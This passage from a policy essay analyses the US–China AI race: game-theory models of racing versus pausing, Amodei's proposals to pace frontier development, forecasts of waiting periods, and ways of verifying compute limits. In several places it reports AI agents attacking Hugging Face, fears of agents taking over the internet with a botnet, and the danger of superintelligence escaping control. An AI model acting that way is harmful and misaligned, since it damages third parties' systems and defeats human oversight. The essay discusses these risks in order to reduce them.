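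AI today is closest to the last column, because public tests show roughly who is ahead. In that column, the leading team's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's argument that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that lengthens the lead but makes rivals more hostile could leave safety no higher than before.

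In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a state with a lower score can still win. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. They also found that when capabilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive.

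Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. Accurate measurements of the gap between the two countries could make the race more reckless if an eight-month lead in AI is worth nearly everything, but they should make both countries safer if it is worth little.

A longer lead can also make the follower more desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that a leader can sometimes get its rival to show restraint by sharing some of its own technology, though in some cases only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

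### When would both sides rather hold back?

Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium would serve each state's own interest. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a state can race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to do so against one that races.

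The result depends on C, the harm from loss of control compared with the benefit of winning safely. Take two evenly matched states that gain nothing if the other wins, and suppose that capability largely decides who does. Their equations then give three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race if it didn't.
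- If C is above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

On the formula's scale, C = 1.6 corresponds to a v of about 0.6. So two states that both put v at 0.3 would race, while two that put it at 0.7 could agree to pause. In the model, a large lead can also produce a fourth outcome, the one that opponents of an American pause fear, in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

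In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is self-defeating on its own assumptions, but they first show why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Building gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and holding back gives 80%, so it builds. In the formula, w and v are both 0 and the limit on q is 10%. The United States would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one from 20% to 5%.

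Their main argument starts from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished. An AI able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own government. Each of these dangers gets worse as the military advantage grows. People who doubt that the advantage would be so large can dismiss much of this argument, but they also have less reason to race.

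Secrecy does not solve the problem. If China can spy on the American project, it can copy the work and keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think China might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

The formula leaves out war. If racing carried a 5% chance of a war as bad as loss of control, and waiting carried none, the limit in the first case would rise from 15% to 21%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Waiting could also lead to war, since a country that saw its lead disappearing might be tempted to strike.

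A race could leave both countries worse off even without war or loss of control. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, suggests that if neither country gained a decisive advantage, they might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and less trust. The stronger country could still be less safe than it was before the race.

For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. They reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

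Which of the two games a government is playing depends partly on its own estimate of p. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates the threshold between them. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If one side builds alone, it wins with probability 1 − p and causes a disaster with probability p. When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back does not expect to lose by waiting.

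Both governments therefore have to consider the danger serious. If Beijing put the risk at 20% and Washington at 2%, Washington would want to keep building even if it could verify that China had stopped.

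## Can a slowdown be arranged so that no rival gains from it?

The United States leads China by about eight months, so it can slow down for about that long without falling behind. Many people who want a slowdown think making AI safe will take longer. A slowdown that China joined could last for years, but each country would have to be able to catch the other cheating. So far the two governments have agreed on little more than a hotline.

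### Spending the lead

In his 2023 essay on the pause debate, Scott Alexander described a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for about as long as their lead allowed. If they stop too early, they use up their lead studying weak models and have none left when dangerous ones are built. But nobody can be sure in advance which model will be dangerous, so developers who wait for clear proof may wait too long.

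On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In January he had written that slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

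He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

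1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.
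3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes Anthropic's promise as the first unilateral step of its kind by an AI laboratory, but a modest one.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also thinks democracies slowing down by themselves can give up only as much time as their lead over projects associated with the CCP. If they slowed by more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead. He writes that the projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided those risks, he adds, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

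His comparison of how careful Chinese and American companies are is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, where he writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may be trying harder than Chinese ones to prevent such failures, but they are not yet succeeding.

Amodei's limit also allows less time than he says would help. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but the whole American lead is only about eight months. Getting the rest would require a longer lead or Chinese restraint, and Amodei wants to pursue both. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

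### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors, one after another, without any human understanding the process.

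Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how much time each version would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

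These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that companies keep applying the rule as AI speeds up. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's other promise, to delay a large training run by six weeks, would gain only two or three days. Research would continue during the delay, so the later run would start with better methods.

If these figures are about right, the longer waiting period would use up around half of an eight-month lead, which is within Amodei's limit with some room for error. It would exceed the limit if the lead were only two months, as DeepSeek's own test results implied.

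Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the waiting period is a good start but far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington is serious before negotiations begin. Amodei's main plan is to use the American lead to go slower, but Lifland would fall back on this only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race. Developers would then resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

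Amodei and Lifland differ mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he seldom mentions international coordination in his November essay. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Bostrom's model falls between them. In it, just halving the risk takes about three times as long as the American lead, even with a burst of early progress.

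### A gift to China?

Amodei's competitors welcomed the September essay. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

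Others suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A general speed limit would suit whichever company was ahead when it began, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

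Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instincts.

The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) gave the fullest reason for this view in *The AI danger that matters most?*, where he quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a company that sells AI-driven weapons. During the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles. Brose argues, much as Amodei did in January, that a country behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps build better AI.

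This is a good argument against slowing by more than the lead but a poor one against slowing by less, because a country that is still ahead still has the better AI for building the next generation. Thiessen is attacking a freeze, which Amodei did not propose. A more practical objection is that Congress is slow to change laws, so a waiting period that was safe when it passed might be dangerous a year later if China had advanced faster than expected. Such a law would need a quick way to suspend it.

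China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, and according to Stan, China called the plan a Cold War script. The reaction is understandable, because under Amodei's plan American companies slow down only while China stays behind, and Washington works to keep it there.

Bauschard fears that a very large American lead would make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic's *2028* had argued instead that a large lead would give Washington the leverage to bring China into cooperation. Both effects are possible. Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they may make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

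### Should a careful company stop first?

In the autumn, a related argument began over what individual companies and their staff should do. Alexander's post "Against SURA" discussed the strategy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that people who think their company is building something that could destroy the world should stop at once and warn the public and governments. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to campaigners who put most or all of their effort into SURA.

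Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's ranking in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He also wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which the careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

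Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is in practice almost the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who believe they are the good side speed up so that they have time to do good later. His argument also applies between countries. A Chinese company that thought American developers were reckless could reason the same way, and each side's acceleration would confirm the other's fears.

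Plan C still covers a case that SURA leaves open, in which a careful company stops and nobody follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a different response to that case. The company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment research and products, and resume training if its rivals did not pause. The most it could lose is the time it had spent waiting. Irving also rejects Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, because a conditional promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which he thinks companies seldom do.

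A national government could use Irving's design. It could announce a three-month pause, say which Chinese actions would extend it, and resume if it saw none of them. If it started with an eight-month lead, it would still be about five months ahead after a failed attempt.

### A slowdown that both countries join

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown.

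The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, split the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying limits. It also wants countries' AI institutes to work together on the technical side of verification.

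Preparing gives up hardly any of the lead, so it makes sense even for someone who expects China to refuse. It may also be impossible to prepare in a hurry. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that there will be no multi-year process to build a bureaucracy that understands verification, and that a president will instead have to make critical decisions quickly in an emergency, with whatever tools already exist.

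The AI Futures Project has published a more ambitious scheme, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which governments coordinate internationally before they regulate much at home. The project now accepts that domestic rules may have to come first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

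Opponents often respond to such proposals as if the United States would be stopping alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this in a dialogue where a supporter proposes an agreement that the United States and China can both check and enforce, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause. The supporter quotes the activist group Pause AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom want China to take part.

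The satire is fair to many politicians, but it makes the supporter's case too easy, because the opponent never argues that a mutual agreement is unattainable and that campaigning for one would therefore restrain only the United States. Amodei in January and Aschenbrenner before him both made similar arguments. Also, not every serious proposal is mutual from the start. Lifland's plan begins with an American pause before China has agreed to anything.

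Alexander's supporter expects China to have a stronger incentive than the United States to agree to a slowdown, because China is losing the race. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks that to get a mutual deal, Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress.

Much depends on what the two sides would freeze. If each stopped at its present level, China would stay eight months behind for as long as the agreement lasted, and Salib thinks it would reject those terms. The two sides could instead set a common ceiling at the level of today's best American models, so that the United States would stop now and China would stop once it caught up. China would have much more reason to sign this version, but the United States would give up its lead and the protection that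 lead provides if the agreement collapses.

Threats and concessions would also achieve little if Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was safe. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) therefore wants to make China "properly scared" of AI. The November warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some people in the Party already are, and American leaders may need as much persuading as Chinese leaders.

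### How would each side check the other?

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates methods that a country can use without its rival's permission from methods that need cooperation. A country can already look for large data centres by satellite, follow purchases of chips and power equipment, and recruit spies. These methods can find a big building, but they reveal little about what the computers inside are doing.

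If the two countries cooperated, they could register each advanced chip as it left the factory, because only a few factories in the world can make them. Inspectors could then visit data centres to make sure each chip was where its owner said. To check how the chips were being used, they could repeat small parts of a training run and see whether the results matched the developer's records. The two sides could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be hard to use together to train a large model. Some of these checks need equipment that both countries trust not to leak secrets or give false readings, which is a harder problem than counting chips.

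Simple arithmetic shows how much hidden computing power would matter. The assumption here is that an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations. The last column is for a model that takes 50 times as many operations to train.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to train a GPT-4-sized model | Time for a run 50 times larger |
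|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 16 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 19 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 6 days | 9.5 months |

A few hundred chips in a basement therefore do not threaten an agreement on frontier models. Anyone breaking it would need something like 100,000 H100s, or a little under half as many of Nvidia's newer B300s. If the H100s were all in one place, they would use about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, which is hard to hide.

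### Where could cheating escape notice?

A country could hide its chips by spreading them across many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each would look much like ordinary data centres. Training one model across distant sites is slower and less efficient, but it is possible. China may already have the chips. If smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia, as trade data suggest, that would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. An agreement that registered only new chips would miss them all. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, or some chips could disappear before anyone counted them.

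Telling permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones would be harder still. Alexander's supporter suggests that both countries could stop training new models while continuing to run existing ones for their users. But developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers. Running large numbers of AI agents to research better AI looks similar too. If automated research is the main danger, an agreement that let both countries keep running existing models could miss most of it. The AI Futures Project favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, but inspectors would have the same trouble telling that research from ordinary business.

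Ideas are even harder to inspect, because researchers can work out a better training method on paper or with a few chips. Each improvement reduces the computing power needed to train a forbidden model. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years. The signatories would have to keep lowering the limit, or the agreement would gradually stop working.

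An agreement can survive some cheating as long as inspectors find it before the cheater gains a dangerous advantage. Suppose the United States and China both agreed to stop at their present levels, and China secretly continued at full speed. It would need about eight months to catch up, and American intelligence would have that long to notice. If the United States cheated instead, its existing lead would grow from the first day. China would therefore have more reason to insist on strict inspections, though American critics usually imagine China as the one cheating.

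A treaty without inspections can be worse than no treaty, as the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban showed. Inspectors under an AI treaty could still miss a laboratory, but they would make a frontier programme more expensive and much riskier to hide.

### What have the two governments agreed?

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in his November essay. The hotline could be very useful if, say, a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers and the Chinese government mistook it for a deliberate attack, but the hotline does not slow AI development.

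In November, the two sides held talks in Shenzhen about guardrails for AI and human involvement in military decisions. President Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a statement of principle with no way to check compliance. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would also leave both countries free to train whatever models they liked.

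Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly agreed to limit training or to allow foreign inspection of its data centres. Trump has rejected global rules for AI. American companies have made voluntary commitments at home. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, but the accord does not bind China.

Xi has called for international coordination on AI, and in 2025 he proposed a world organisation for it. He risks little by doing so. A country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leading country, and it looks reasonable if the leading country refuses them. His statements are therefore weak evidence that China would accept inspectors.

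They do make it harder to assume that China would refuse, since the American president is currently the one openly rejecting common rules. Washington could test Xi's sincerity without slowing down, for example by proposing a joint register of advanced chips. If Beijing refused even that, the case for a mutual slowdown would be much weaker. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point to a problem that would remain even if both leaders were sincere: most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

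### Could enforcement itself create a tyranny?

Belrose fears that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny, as does Matthew Barnett, who had written about the danger of an AI pause that never ends. Falling costs make cheating easier, and the argument is that they would also make enforcement more intrusive. In its first years, an agreement might have to cover only a few hundred large data centres. As chips and methods improved, ever smaller computers could train dangerous models, so inspectors would have to watch universities, then small companies, and perhaps eventually people's homes. A government able to do that everywhere would be very hard to remove. People who supported a pause because they feared Chinese authoritarianism might then have helped to make authoritarianism worldwide.

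Alexander's supporter replies that monitoring data centres would be less intrusive than things countries have already accepted, such as nuclear monitoring. The record of nuclear inspection supports this up to a point. Under a missile treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites worldwide. These inspections haven't given anyone control over ordinary people's lives, because making a bomb requires rare materials and large, specialised plants. For now, training a frontier model also requires rare chips and large buildings.

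Nuclear inspectors have also had limited power. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can report violations, but governments have to decide how to respond. That weakness is reassuring to people who fear tyranny, but not to those who think a single violation could end the world.

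The nuclear comparison becomes less convincing over time, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, while enriching uranium has not become cheap enough to do at home. The comparison is also weaker because Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which is closer to policing what people may study than to counting materials, as nuclear inspectors do. Barnett's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a pause that lasted decades or covered research than to a limit of a few years on the largest data centres.

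The design of an agreement could reduce the danger further. Alexander's supporter suggests that the two countries decide in advance what evidence of safety would end the pause. They could also make the agreement lapse unless both governments renewed it, and inspect each other instead of creating a world authority. Each country would then be free to leave, and neither could use the agreement to rule the other.

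A slowdown agreement between the United States and China would protect those two countries better than any others. To keep the agreement working, they would have to stop other countries from training frontier models too, by withholding chips or perhaps by force. India or Brazil would then have to live under limits that two foreign governments had set and could lift for themselves whenever they both chose.
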